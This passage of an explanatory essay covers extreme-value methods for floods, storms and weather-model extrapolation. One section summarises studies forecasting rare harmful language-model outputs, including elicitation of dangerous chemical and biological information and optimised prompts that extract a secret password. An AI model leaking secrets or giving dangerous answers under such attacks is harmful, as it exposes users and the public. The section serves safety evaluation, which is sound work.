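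Evidence that no large flood occurred is also useful, even without flow measurements. Suppose a bridge on the example river has stood for 250 years, and any flood above 2,600 would have destroyed it. The chance of no such flood in 250 years is 92% with a shape of 0 and 12% with a shape of 0.2, so the bridge's survival favours a shape of 0 over 0.2 by about 7.5 to 1.

Bulletin 17C handles this with a perception threshold, the smallest flood in a given year that would have left evidence an investigator could find today. If a year has no such evidence, analysts record its flood as between zero and the threshold. *An algorithm for computing moments-based flood quantile estimates* describes the calculation. The analyst fits a curve to the gauge record, uses it to estimate what the unseen floods below the threshold would contribute on average, adds the measured historical floods, and refits the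 curve. The analyst then repeats the estimate and the refit until the curve stops changing.

Geological evidence can extend a river's flood record by centuries. The Arkansas River at Pueblo, Colorado, has 85 recorded peaks between 1864 and 1976, and geological evidence extends the period covered back to 1165. For the American River at Fair Oaks, California, such evidence covers about 2,000 years.

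The method depends heavily on the threshold, which England and colleagues admit may be a rough approximation. If the bridge would actually have survived any flood up to 3,500, its survival favours a shape of 0 by only 1.6 to 1. Analysts also must not start the period at the earliest recorded flood, because that leaves out the quiet years before it and makes large floods look too frequent. The further back they start, the less reason they have to think the climate and the river channel were like today's.

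### Letting the climate change

Bulletin 17C assumes that the chance of a flood of a given size stays the same over time. It tells analysts to account for a changing climate when there is enough scientific evidence of one, for example by using parameters that vary over time, but it does not evaluate any method for doing so.

The simplest version lets the location rise steadily, so that μ in year t is μ₀ + βt. This adds a fourth quantity to estimate from the same 50 floods. On the example river with a shape of 0, the standard error of β is about 2 cubic metres per second per year, even if the scale and shape are known. A real rise of 100 cubic metres per second over the 50 years would equal about one standard error, so it would go undetected in most records, even though it would turn the 200-year flood into roughly a 120-year flood.

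Analysts can just as easily make the opposite mistake and extrapolate a trend that arose by chance. England and colleagues warn that a process whose underlying probabilities never change can still produce apparent trends that last for decades or centuries. Physical evidence about why floods should be changing, such as climate projections, can help, but errors in the climate model then carry over into the flood estimate.

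### Forecasting rare AI failures

Language model developers also have much shorter records than they need. They may test a model on thousands of queries before users send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to estimate the worst result among billions of queries from a test of thousands.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer in testing may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance p the query's elicitation probability. It lets them measure how close each query came to causing a failure, even if no failure occurred. They convert it to a score,

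ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the straight line continues, −ln p falls by a quarter of its latest value with every tenfold increase in queries, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%.

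A straight line here is equivalent to a shape parameter of 0. Jones and colleagues therefore choose the shape in advance, whereas a hydrologist would normally estimate it. They base this choice on an analogy with the regular way language models' errors shrink as training increases. The analogy is suggestive but doesn't prove that the shape is 0.

They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 queries, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model answering the query would produce one particular harmful sentence.

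Forecasts from the line through the top ten scores were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a normal curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. This is a good reason to extrapolate from the most extreme available cases. But although 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error of 1.7 implies that the rest missed by a geometric average of more than 1,000 times. Larger tests gave better forecasts, with 86% falling within a factor of ten when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000.

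The method did much better in a smaller experiment closer to real use, in which Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each query and checked them for a key word. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. None of their experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, but forecasting billions of queries from a thousand would require extrapolating by a factor of a million or more.

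Angell, Singhal and colleagues followed this up in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) by improving the measurement of each query's risk. They altered a model to make harmful answers common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than questioning the original model repeatedly. Using the results for 30% of 7,725 reworded questions, they accurately predicted the worst risks among the other 70%. This was an easy test of extrapolation, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split put rewordings of the same questions in both groups.

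Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026) search for rare failures in stages instead of extrapolating. If one prompt in ten passes a moderate level of severity, one in ten of those passes a higher level, and one in ten of those passes the highest, the chance of the highest is one in 1,000. At each stage they generate new prompts near the worst ones so far, and as few as 200 trials can be enough. But they build the prompts from random numbers, and say the resulting probabilities are for comparing models, not for estimating how often real users would see a failure. Schwarzer and Niekum (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026) prefer extrapolation because deliberately causing severe failures may itself be dangerous.

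### When the cause is new

Schwarzer and Niekum also found the clearest evidence of where extrapolation goes wrong. They applied the method of Jones and colleagues to toxic prompts from real users, scoring each prompt by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested.

One cause they identify is a rare kind of input that the test happens to miss. In an experiment built to show this, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including no attacks, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of including at least one. If the test includes no attacks, the line through its scores describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits.

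Schwarzer and Niekum responded by training the model until the forecast became accurate. This cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not seen in training, and made leaks much less likely. A developer could try the same with a learned flood forecaster. However, the training requires examples of the rare inputs, and they tested it only on new examples of the kinds of input the model had trained on.

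The same problem arises when floods come from different kinds of storm. Suppose floods from ordinary rain on the example river follow the curve with a shape of 0, and a hurricane also strikes once in 100 years on average, producing a flood above 3,000 half the time. The true 200-year flood is then about 3,000. But 61% of 50-year records contain no hurricane, and a hydrologist using one of those would estimate the 200-year flood at about 2,060. England and colleagues suggest fitting a separate curve to each type of flood and combining them, which works only if the record contains enough floods of each type.

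Flooding from a levee breach is even harder to estimate, because the record may contain no examples of it. The depth of water in a street behind a levee is zero in every flood until the levee fails. A longer record of zeros would not show which flood will cause the breach or how deep the water will be. Bulletin 17C does not cover levee breaches, and it says to exclude floods from dam failures when estimating ordinary flood risk.

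Sensors can fail in a similar way. Suppose the river's gauge cannot read above 1,900 and reports every larger flood as 1,900. A hydrologist who knows this can record those floods as "at least 1,900", but one who does not may conclude that the river has a natural upper limit. A warning system that relies on the gauge might have been wrong by at most 100 in smaller floods, but it would be wrong by almost 1,000 in a flood of 2,880. A curve fitted to its earlier errors would not predict this. An engineer could find the limit beforehand by reading the gauge's specification.

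## Experiments that keep the extremes out of training

Someone who extrapolates from ordinary floods usually has to wait for a larger one to check the extrapolation. Researchers can avoid the wait by removing the largest recorded events from the training data, training a model on the rest, and testing it on the events they removed. These events are out of distribution for the model, but the researchers know what happened in each.

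### Why a random split is not enough

Developers commonly hold back a random part of their data for testing. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training and test sets can then contain similarly extreme storms. If a developer holds back 20% of all recorded events at random, the largest event has a 20% chance of landing in the test set, and the two largest have a 4% chance of both landing there. On average, the test set contains 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 0.25 events larger than everything in the training set, however long the record is. Splitting the data by hour or day is even less useful, because hours from the same storm end up in both sets.

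Watson (2022), in *Machine learning applications for weather and climate need greater focus on extremes*, called for a second test set made up of the most extreme events. Ideally, researchers would set these events aside before developing the model, so that they could not choose settings that happen to suit those events. Watson also complained that many studies used "extreme" for anything above the 90th to 99th percentile of daily values, which means events that occur every 10 to 100 days.

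### River models and rarer floods

Later work on rivers builds on a test in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events* (Frame, Kratzert and colleagues, 2022). They used daily weather and flow data from 498 US river basins and estimated the return period of each year's largest flood. They trained models only on years in which this was five years or less, and tested them on the other years between 1996 and 2014.

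Frame and colleagues' main learned model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that updates a set of internal memory values each day. They compared it with an LSTM constrained to account for all the water entering and leaving a basin, the Sacramento model (a traditional simplified model of soil moisture and runoff), and the physics-based US National Water Model. They fitted both LSTMs and the Sacramento model only to the restricted years. They could not recalibrate the National Water Model, so it had the advantage of a calibration period that included the large floods.

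The table shows the median result across basins. Efficiency is the Nash–Sutcliffe score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. For the "all years" column, Frame and colleagues trained the first three models on 1981–1995 without removing any floods.

| Model | Efficiency, years with rarer floods | Error in highest 2% of flows, all years | Error in highest 2% of flows, years with rarer floods |
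|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.81 | −7% | −17% |
| Water-conserving LSTM | 0.77 | −13% | −24% |
| Sacramento model | 0.66 | −16% | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.67 | −13% | −20% |

All four models underestimated the highest flows, and by more in the years with rarer floods. The LSTM probably did worse in those years mostly because they were harder to predict. The National Water Model was identical in both tests, but its error still grew by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the LSTM. The remaining three points might come from leaving the large floods out of the LSTM's training data, though Frame and colleagues warn that this measure is volatile.

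The LSTM also had the smallest average error on yearly peaks at every level of rarity except return periods of 25 to 100 years, where the National Water Model did slightly better. The LSTM had the smallest average error even on the 84 floods with estimated return periods above 100 years. Frame and colleagues concluded that hydrologists were wrong to expect learned models to become unreliable in extreme events.

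That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. More than three-quarters of the test years had floods with return periods of only 5 to 25 years, so most of the extrapolation was modest. The cut-off was also set separately for each basin, while the LSTM trained on all the basins together. A 5-year flood in a wet basin can produce more runoff per square kilometre than a 100-year flood in a dry one, so the training data may well have included floods on other rivers that were larger than many of those in the test.

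Watson describes a similar experiment by Nevo and colleagues on maps of flooding in India and Bangladesh. They hid each basin's worst flood in five years, along with any other that came within 30 cm of it. The model's median performance on the hidden floods was about as good as on typical ones, but it did badly on a few.

*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation* (Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Frame test with a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a traditional model that tracks water through the basin. The hybrid and the plain LSTM performed about equally well in most cases. In the most extreme floods, the hybrid had slightly smaller errors and produced higher peaks, while the distribution of the plain LSTM's simulated extremes had no tail.

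### Why some river models level off

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated the highest flow a trained LSTM can predict. They trained LSTMs on ten years of data from 196 Swiss river basins and withheld no floods from those years. The largest flow in the training data, from August 2005, was equivalent to 183 mm of water a day over the whole basin, but the trained model could not predict more than 73 mm a day, whatever the weather.

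The limit follows from how an LSTM computes its output. Each memory value c passes through the function tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and a gate o then multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1:

h = o × tanh(c).

The predicted flow is a weighted sum of these h values plus a constant. It therefore cannot exceed the constant plus the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which are fixed once training ends. Training could have produced weights large enough to reach 183 mm, but that flood was one day among about 700,000 in the data, so a model can get an excellent average score without matching it.

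Predictions flatten well before they reach the limit. Raising c from 1 to 2 increases tanh(c) from 0.76 to 0.96, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds only about 0.03. Earlier researchers had blamed this saturation for low flood peaks. Baste and colleagues found that it was only part of the explanation, because in one-day storms the memory values were not fully saturated. The other part is how the memory changes each day:

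new c = f × old c + i × g.

Here f and i are gates between 0 and 1, and g depends on the day's weather but lies between −1 and 1. One day of rain, however heavy, can therefore add at most 1 to any memory value. In the Swiss models, the gates kept much of the information about an extreme storm from entering the memory.

To measure the effect, Baste and colleagues took 201 very wet days in 25 basins and replaced the recorded rain with amounts that Swiss meteorologists estimate for return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years. As the rain increased, the LSTM turned a smaller share of it into river flow. In real basins that share tends to rise, because saturated ground absorbs little more water. The hybrid model did not show the LSTM's decline. Using a larger LSTM and adding 531 US basins, with flows of up to 299 mm a day, helped but did not reliably solve the problem.

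Baste and colleagues preferred altered rainfall because they consider withholding tests unrealistic, since nobody building a working flood model would leave out the largest known floods. Their method is also closer to another of Watson's proposals, to scale up a model's inputs to about five standard deviations beyond the highest values in the data. Watson thought even larger increases reasonable for thunderstorm rain, because one US river had reached 200 times its 10-year flow. However, nobody knows how much water the Swiss rivers would really carry in the altered storms, so Baste and colleagues could only compare the LSTM with the hybrid and with what hydrologists understand about runoff. They also changed the rain without changing the temperature or sunshine to match.

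These results are compatible with those of Frame and colleagues, because an LSTM with a ceiling on its predictions can still beat other models on most rare floods, as long as few of the test floods come near that ceiling.

### Hurricanes removed from the record

The best-controlled of these experiments is by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They trained FourCastNet, a learned global weather model, on five versions of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2015:

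- the complete data
- the data without any moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all hurricanes of Category 3 and above, and 25% of the data
- the data with 25% removed at random, but with all the strong hurricanes kept
- the data without strong storms in the western Pacific
- the data without strong storms in the North Atlantic

They trained five copies of the model on each version, then tested the copies on forecasting the pressure in 20 storms from 2018 to 2023. The pressure in each storm fell below 970 hPa, which is roughly Category 5 in ERA5.

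The models trained without strong hurricanes failed to forecast them. In all their forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023, the storm weakened at first and then slowly strengthened, but its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on the complete or randomly thinned data went below 970 hPa. Across the 20 storms, intensification in the forecasts from the models trained without strong hurricanes slowed sharply as the pressure approached 988 hPa, the limit of their training data. If a storm was already stronger than that when the forecast began, these models predicted that it would weaken. A few of their forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

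The models trained on randomly thinned data did about as well as those trained on the complete data, so having less data did not cause the failure. Ordinary scores did not reveal the failure, because the models trained without strong hurricanes matched the others on global weather, hurricane tracks, and Category 1 and 2 storms.

Even with every strong hurricane removed, the training data still included many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure. These did not help, probably because they depend on contrasts between warm and cold air, while hurricanes get their energy from heat released by condensing water vapour. Training on strong hurricanes from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong western Pacific storms correctly predicted that every tested storm there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. On three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as the models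 trained on all the data.

The experiment covered one model and one kind of storm, and newer systems forecast hurricanes better. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system, trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database, that predicts intensity more accurately than specialised regional models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that operational AI models outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than worldwide. But neither study withheld the strongest storms from training, so their results do not show how the systems would handle a storm stronger than any on record. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to share FourCastNet's weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but the team did not test this.

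### Dubai's storm and transfer from elsewhere

The success with storms from another ocean may explain a forecast that had looked like extrapolation. On 16 April 2024, rainfall over a 100-kilometre square around Dubai averaged 60 mm in 12 hours, according to ERA5. (ERA5 smooths out local peaks. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier reported 144 mm at Dubai Airport in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*.) The highest value for the same square in the training data of three learned models was 33 mm, but two of them, GraphCast and AIFS, had forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead.

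Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, distinguish two ways a model could predict an event unprecedented in its region. In extrapolation, it predicts the event from weaker ones in the same place. In translocation, it applies what it learned from similar events elsewhere that were at least as strong. Translocation was possible for Dubai's rain because the same type of storm had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

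To test for it, they retrained GraphCast on altered data in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 mm in 12 hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged. The retrained model's forecast for the 2024 storm fell to just above 30 mm. The model still predicted the winds and pressure well, and its global scores on 72 other dates barely changed.

This shows that the original forecast depended on what GraphCast had learned from other places, but it is weaker evidence against extrapolation than the hurricane experiment. Sun and colleagues left the heavy storms in the data and changed their rainfall, which in effect taught the model that such storms never produce more than 30 mm. A model that could extrapolate might have learned the same false rule. The researchers acknowledge that a definitive test would require removing the storms and training from scratch, which they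 considered too expensive.

Sun and colleagues also looked at five of the heaviest rainstorms of the same type elsewhere. About 90 to 100 mm fell in 12 hours, and GraphCast forecast 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a storm with 126 mm. A model that underestimates events within its training range is unlikely to do well beyond it. But rarity may not be the only cause. The third model, FuXi, forecast about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. The storm was equally rare at both lead times, so they mostly blame the model's tendency to smooth out small-scale detail, which worsens with lead time.

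An evaluator can therefore learn little from a local record about whether an event is new to a model. Sun and colleagues estimated the Dubai storm's return period at about 150 years (with a 90% interval from 38 to 140,000 years), but the worldwide training data contained many similar storms. The harder test is an event stronger than any of its kind anywhere in the data, such as a Category 5 hurricane for the FourCastNet models trained on none above Category 2.

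### Generating storms as large as Harvey

Tsao and colleagues seem to have got the opposite result with StormGen, which generates hourly maps of rainfall over southeast Texas. It is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible output in many small steps. Given the first hours of a storm, it can produce any number of possible continuations. The researchers removed the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity from ten years of data, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017, and then generated 32 continuations for each.

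The generated storms filled the range excluded from training. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. This share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet. The boundary applied to combinations of duration and intensity, so the training data could still include storms as long as some withheld ones, and others as intense. Tsao and colleagues also set the model to produce an extreme storm, without specifying its duration or intensity. FourCastNet received only the state of the atmosphere and had to predict whether the storm would become extreme.

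The Harvey results show the difference between generating storms and forecasting them. Starting from a single hour of rain, StormGen produced 64 continuations. Over the next 24 hours, they brought a median of 268 mm to two Houston watersheds, compared with 168 mm in the reference data, and one in ten brought more than about 460 mm. The median was 60% too high as a forecast of Harvey, but engineers could still use the set to test a drainage system against similar storms, because it includes Harvey's total and much higher ones.

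A generator only has to produce storms that could happen, while a forecaster has to estimate how likely a particular storm is to become extreme. Suppose one in 100 storms that begin like Harvey becomes extreme. A generator set to produce extremes would give extreme continuations for all 100, and a town that used them as warnings would get 99 false alarms. The withholding test could not reveal these false alarms because it includes only extremes that occurred. Tsao and colleagues say that StormGen's storms tend to be too long and too wet, and that their frequency needs calibration before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities.

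### A test against 92,000 simulated years

To check whether a model produces extremes at the right frequency, researchers need a record far longer than any that exists. In *Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather*, Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues (2026) made one with a simplified physics-based climate model. They used 100 years of its output to train two emulators, which are learned models that imitate the climate model with much less computation. They then generated 92,000 years with the emulators and compared them with 92,000 further years from the climate model.

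A given place has about a 5% chance of a 2,000-year heatwave in the 100 training years. In 92,000 years it should have about 46, enough to measure their frequency with a standard error of about 15%. No test that withholds extremes from real weather data could come close to that precision.

Both emulators produced events with return periods much longer than 100 years, and the weather patterns during their most extreme heat over France resembled those in the climate model. But their estimated return periods were often wrong. One emulator consistently underestimated extremes because of the same smoothing that affected FuXi. Both had seasonal errors, apparently because they did not track soil moisture. After Wikner and colleagues corrected the emulators' mean and standard deviation, the emulators gave more accurate results than extreme value theory.

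This result is more encouraging than the hurricane experiment's, but it may not show extrapolation. If about 5% of places had a 2,000-year heatwave during the training years, the emulators had many examples to learn from, though none from the place being tested. They may have transferred what they learned from other places, as GraphCast did for Dubai.

The result also concerns an artificial climate, with coarse resolution and ocean temperatures that repeat every year. An emulator could imitate that climate perfectly and still be wrong about real heatwaves. Paciorek and Cooley had no comparable record to check the learned climate model behind their estimates of 10,000-year rainfall. If that model made the largest storms too weak, comparing fitted curves with its own output would not have revealed the error.

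### Only events already on file

Withholding extreme events from training tests extrapolation more cleanly than waiting for a record-breaking storm does. When a real forecast fails, meteorologists often can't tell whether the event was too unusual, the starting data were poor or the weather was unpredictable. In the hurricane experiment, the only difference between the models that failed and those that succeeded after random thinning of their training data was whether that data included strong storms. FourCastNet takes relatively little computing to train, but training the 25 copies still took about 700 days of computing time on a single graphics processor, or a week on 100 of them.

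However, the experiment tests a model trained without the largest floods, whereas an agency would train its working system on all its data and want to know how that system handles a flood larger than any on record. To apply the result, the agency has to assume that the step from the record to a larger flood resembles the step from the cut-off to the record. A failure is therefore more informative than a success. If a flood model's predictions level off when its developers withhold the largest floods, they have good reason to distrust it above the present record. A model that passes may still level off at slightly larger floods.

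Researchers also can't withhold an event they have no data on, such as a levee breach that has never happened. Sun and colleagues could remove strong hurricanes because forecasters have recorded many of them. To get storms stronger than any in the data, researchers have to simulate them. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025), for example, uses an emulator to steer a climate model towards rare events.

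## Flood forecasts checked across thousands of rivers

An agency can test its working system on very large floods without waiting centuries if it looks at enough rivers. Ten years of forecasts for 5,000 gauges should include this many floods of at least the 200-year size:

5,000 × 10 × 0.005 = 250 floods.

Hydrologists call this trading space for time.

### Many gauges, few storms

However, floods from the same storm are not independent trials. If each storm floods 25 gauges, about ten storms caused all 250 floods. The number of storms also varies by chance. If storms arrive independently at an average of ten a decade, a decade will usually have between five and 15 storms, and so between 125 and 375 floods.

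The value of the extra gauges depends on how similar the system's results are within a storm. Let m be the number of gauges each storm floods, and ρ the correlation between the results at any two of them. A standard formula from survey statistics makes n floods worth

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Suppose the system caught 150 of the 250 floods, or 60%.

| Correlation within a storm | Equivalent number of independent floods | Approximate 95% range for the true share caught |
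|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 54–66% |
| 0.1 | 74 | 49–71% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 38–82% |
| 1 | 10 | 30–90% |

Even a weak correlation between gauges removes most of the apparent sample, and installing more gauges in the same places barely helps. With a correlation of 0.5, doubling the number of gauges that each storm floods raises the equivalent number of independent observations from 19.2 to 19.6, whereas doubling the years of record raises it to 38.4.

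### Finley's tornadoes

Evaluators have to decide what counts as a success before they pool results. The classic example is from 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives the counts.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
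| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits | 72 false alarms |
| Finley forecast none | 23 misses | 2,680 correct |

Finley was right 96.6% of the time. But a critic, Gilbert, pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Two other measures leave out the 2,680 easy cases:

recall = hits / (hits + misses) = 28/51 = 55%

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 28/100 = 28%.

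Recall is the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, and precision is the share of his tornado forecasts that came true. Always forecasting "no tornado" gives a recall of zero. Finley had some skill, since 100 tornado forecasts issued at random would have produced only about two hits.

Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, shows how easily a forecaster could exploit percent correct. If Finley had cancelled about half of his tornado forecasts by coin toss, his hits would have fallen to 14 and his false alarms to 37. Recall would have halved, but percent correct would have risen to 97.4%.

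Readers also have to check which false-alarm figure a developer reports. The false alarm *ratio* is the share of warnings that were wrong, which was 72% for Finley. The false alarm *rate* is the share of occasions without an event that got a warning, which was 2.6% for Finley.

Precision tends to fall as events become rarer, even if the system detects them just as well. Suppose a system catches 90% of floods and raises a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without a flood. For 2-year floods, its precision is about 55%. For 200-year floods, it would raise about 73 false alarms per flood, and its precision would be about 1%. A real system would raise fewer false alarms at the higher threshold, but it would have to cut them by a factor of about 100 to keep its precision the same.

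### Google's first global test

In 2024 Google researchers published the best-known test of this kind, for the first version of the company's global river model, an LSTM trained on data from 5,680 gauges. They divided the gauges at random into ten groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the other nine, using data from different years than the ones being predicted, so the test measured how the model would do on rivers with no flow record. They compared the model with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European physics-based system, and concluded that Google's forecasts up to five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day.

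The researchers scored floods with return periods of one, two, five and ten years. A 10-year flood is 20 times as common as a 200-year flood, so even the scores for 10-year floods provide little evidence about forecasts of the most damaging floods. Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, note that some flood agencies act on rarer events, such as the 20-year flood in Zambia's emergency plan.

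Li and colleagues also objected to the way the test defined a hit. The model's predicted flow had to cross the model's own 10-year level within two days of the river crossing its 10-year level. The researchers calculated the first level from the model's simulated past and the second from gauge records. Li and colleagues rescored the published predictions using the gauge-based level for both flows, and required both to cross it on the same day. They also counted floods across all 5,065 rivers in their sample together, because only about 260 of those rivers had a 100-year flood on record. Their results are for estimates of the current day's flow, which is the easiest case.

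| Return period | Recall, Google's rules | Precision, Google's rules | Recall, strict rules | Precision, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 32% | 6% | 7% |
| 50 years | 21% | 21% | 5% | 2% |
| 100 years | 14% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The strict rules are too harsh for judging warnings. Suppose a model always gives 70% of the true flow. If the river's 10-year level is 1,000 cubic metres per second, the model's is 700, and a forecaster who warns at 700 will be right every time. Under the strict rules, each of those warnings counts as a miss. A forecast that is one day out also gets no credit, and a warning of a 100-year flood counts as false if the river only reaches its 90-year level.

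But Google's rules are too lenient for other uses. Engineers who need to know the water's depth can't use a flow estimate that is 30% too low, and a two-day error matters a great deal when the estimate is for today. The strongest finding is that the model missed 86% of 100-year floods even under Google's own rules. Li and colleagues found that the model still outperformed GloFAS, but they argue that the fairer comparison is with the locally calibrated models that many flood agencies use.

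### Google's second version

Google has since replaced that model with version 2, which Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) tested on about 1,220 rivers over 2016–2023 in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*. For each test year, they trained the model without that year or the years on either side. On rivers whose earlier flows were in the training data, its median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was 0.83 for the current day and 0.64 a week ahead. On rivers left out of training, the score a week ahead was 0.48. By this measure, version 2's six-day forecasts were about as good as version 1's estimates for the current day, but on the left-out rivers the gain was only one day.

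These scores cover whole records, so large floods have little effect on them. Cohen and colleagues did not report hits, misses or false alarms for floods of any size, so the paper provides less evidence about extremes than the 2024 test did. Konold and Schulz (2026) asked for these figures in a public comment on the paper. They were especially concerned about GraphCast's weather forecasts, a new input in version 2. These forecasts improved the timing of the predicted flows but made the flows vary less, which could lower the predicted flood peaks at the long lead times where version 2 has its greatest advantage.

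Konold and Schulz also pointed out that dependence between rivers matters when choosing which ones to leave out. If developers choose at random, the training data will often include a gauge a few kilometres from a left-out river that recorded the same storms, which makes the model look better at predicting unfamiliar rivers than it is. The 2024 researchers also tried the harder test of leaving out whole continents and climate zones, but their main results came from the random split.

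### AIFL with real weather forecasts

ECMWF's model AIFL missed most floods in its own test, but its design is more realistic in one respect. Developers usually train river models on reconstructions of past weather, which are more accurate than the forecasts a working system receives. Taccari and colleagues therefore further trained AIFL on ECMWF's archived forecasts for 2016–2019 and tested it on forecasts from later years. They also removed 2,007 gauges that nearly duplicated others.

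AIFL's headline score, a median Kling–Gupta efficiency of 0.66, was measured using weather forecasts for one day ahead. With ten-day forecasts, the score fell to 0.22. Beyond five days, AIFL did worse on the typical river than always predicting the average flow, by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. Nearly all the loss came from poor timing, which suggests that the weather forecasts contributed more to it than the river model did.

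AIFL's false-alarm ratio for 10-year floods was zero with separate flood levels for the model and the gauge, but 71% when the gauge's levels were used for both. For 1.5-year floods, the same change raised the ratio from 15% to 58%.

The results for 20-year floods, again with the gauge's levels, show why it matters how evaluators combine results from different rivers. Taccari and colleagues report a recall of zero and a precision of 12%. A single set of counts could not produce both, because even one hit would make both greater than zero. The figures may be medians or averages of the scores at each gauge. A gauge with one large flood has a recall of either 0% or 100%, so the median is zero whenever the system misses more than half of such floods. AIFL may therefore have caught a few 20-year floods despite the reported recall of zero. Adding up hits and misses across all rivers, as Li and colleagues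 did, avoids this problem.

The choice of flood levels can change how rare an event appears. In January 2024, Storm Henk flooded a small river at Straimont in Belgium, and AIFL predicted a flood six days before the peak. In ECMWF's announcement, Taccari and colleagues called it roughly a 1-in-20-year event, based on AIFL's own flood levels, which are unusually low at this gauge. According to the paper, it was about a 5-year flood by the gauge's levels.

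### A good average and a particular river

A system that catches 60% of 200-year floods worldwide might have a 60% chance of catching one on any river, or it might catch every such flood on 60% of rivers and miss every one on the rest. If each river contributes only one flood, the two cases produce the same pattern of results, however many rivers are included. Evaluators need rivers with at least two such floods to tell the cases apart, and in ten years only five or six of 5,000 gauges would be expected to have them.

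For more common floods and ordinary flows, forecast accuracy varies widely between rivers. Taccari and colleagues compared AIFL with Google's first model at 1,218 gauges. Google's model had the higher median score, but AIFL did better at 43% of the gauges. AIFL scored below zero at 125 gauges, and Google's model did much better at most of these. Extra training on weather forecasts raised AIFL's mean score from 0.21 to 0.44 by improving some very poor results. But scores fell by more than 0.1 on 23% of rivers and rose by that much on only 18%, so an agency responsible for one river could easily have ended up with worse forecasts.

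Evaluators can check how accurate the forecasts are on similar rivers. Cohen and colleagues found that Google's forecasts were most accurate in wet, snowy basins and least accurate in dry ones, where floods rise suddenly. But gauges are scarce in many of the places that most need a global system. Duku (2025), in *Enhancing flood forecasting reliability in data-scarce regions*, describes both GloFAS and Google's service as unreliable in Africa and South America, particularly for rare floods. According to Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*, Google's public map has included "virtual gauges", locations where the company either had no data to check its forecasts or found the forecasts not good enough. Google has now released code that lets local agencies retrain the model on their own flow records, according to Google Research's *The next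 chapter in flood resilience*.

### Gauges that fail in the flood

A test can include only floods that somebody measured, and the worst floods can wash gauges away. Suppose 50 of 250 floods destroy their gauges, and the system misses 80% of those but only 30% of the others. The miss rate in the surviving records would be 30%, but the true rate would be 40%.

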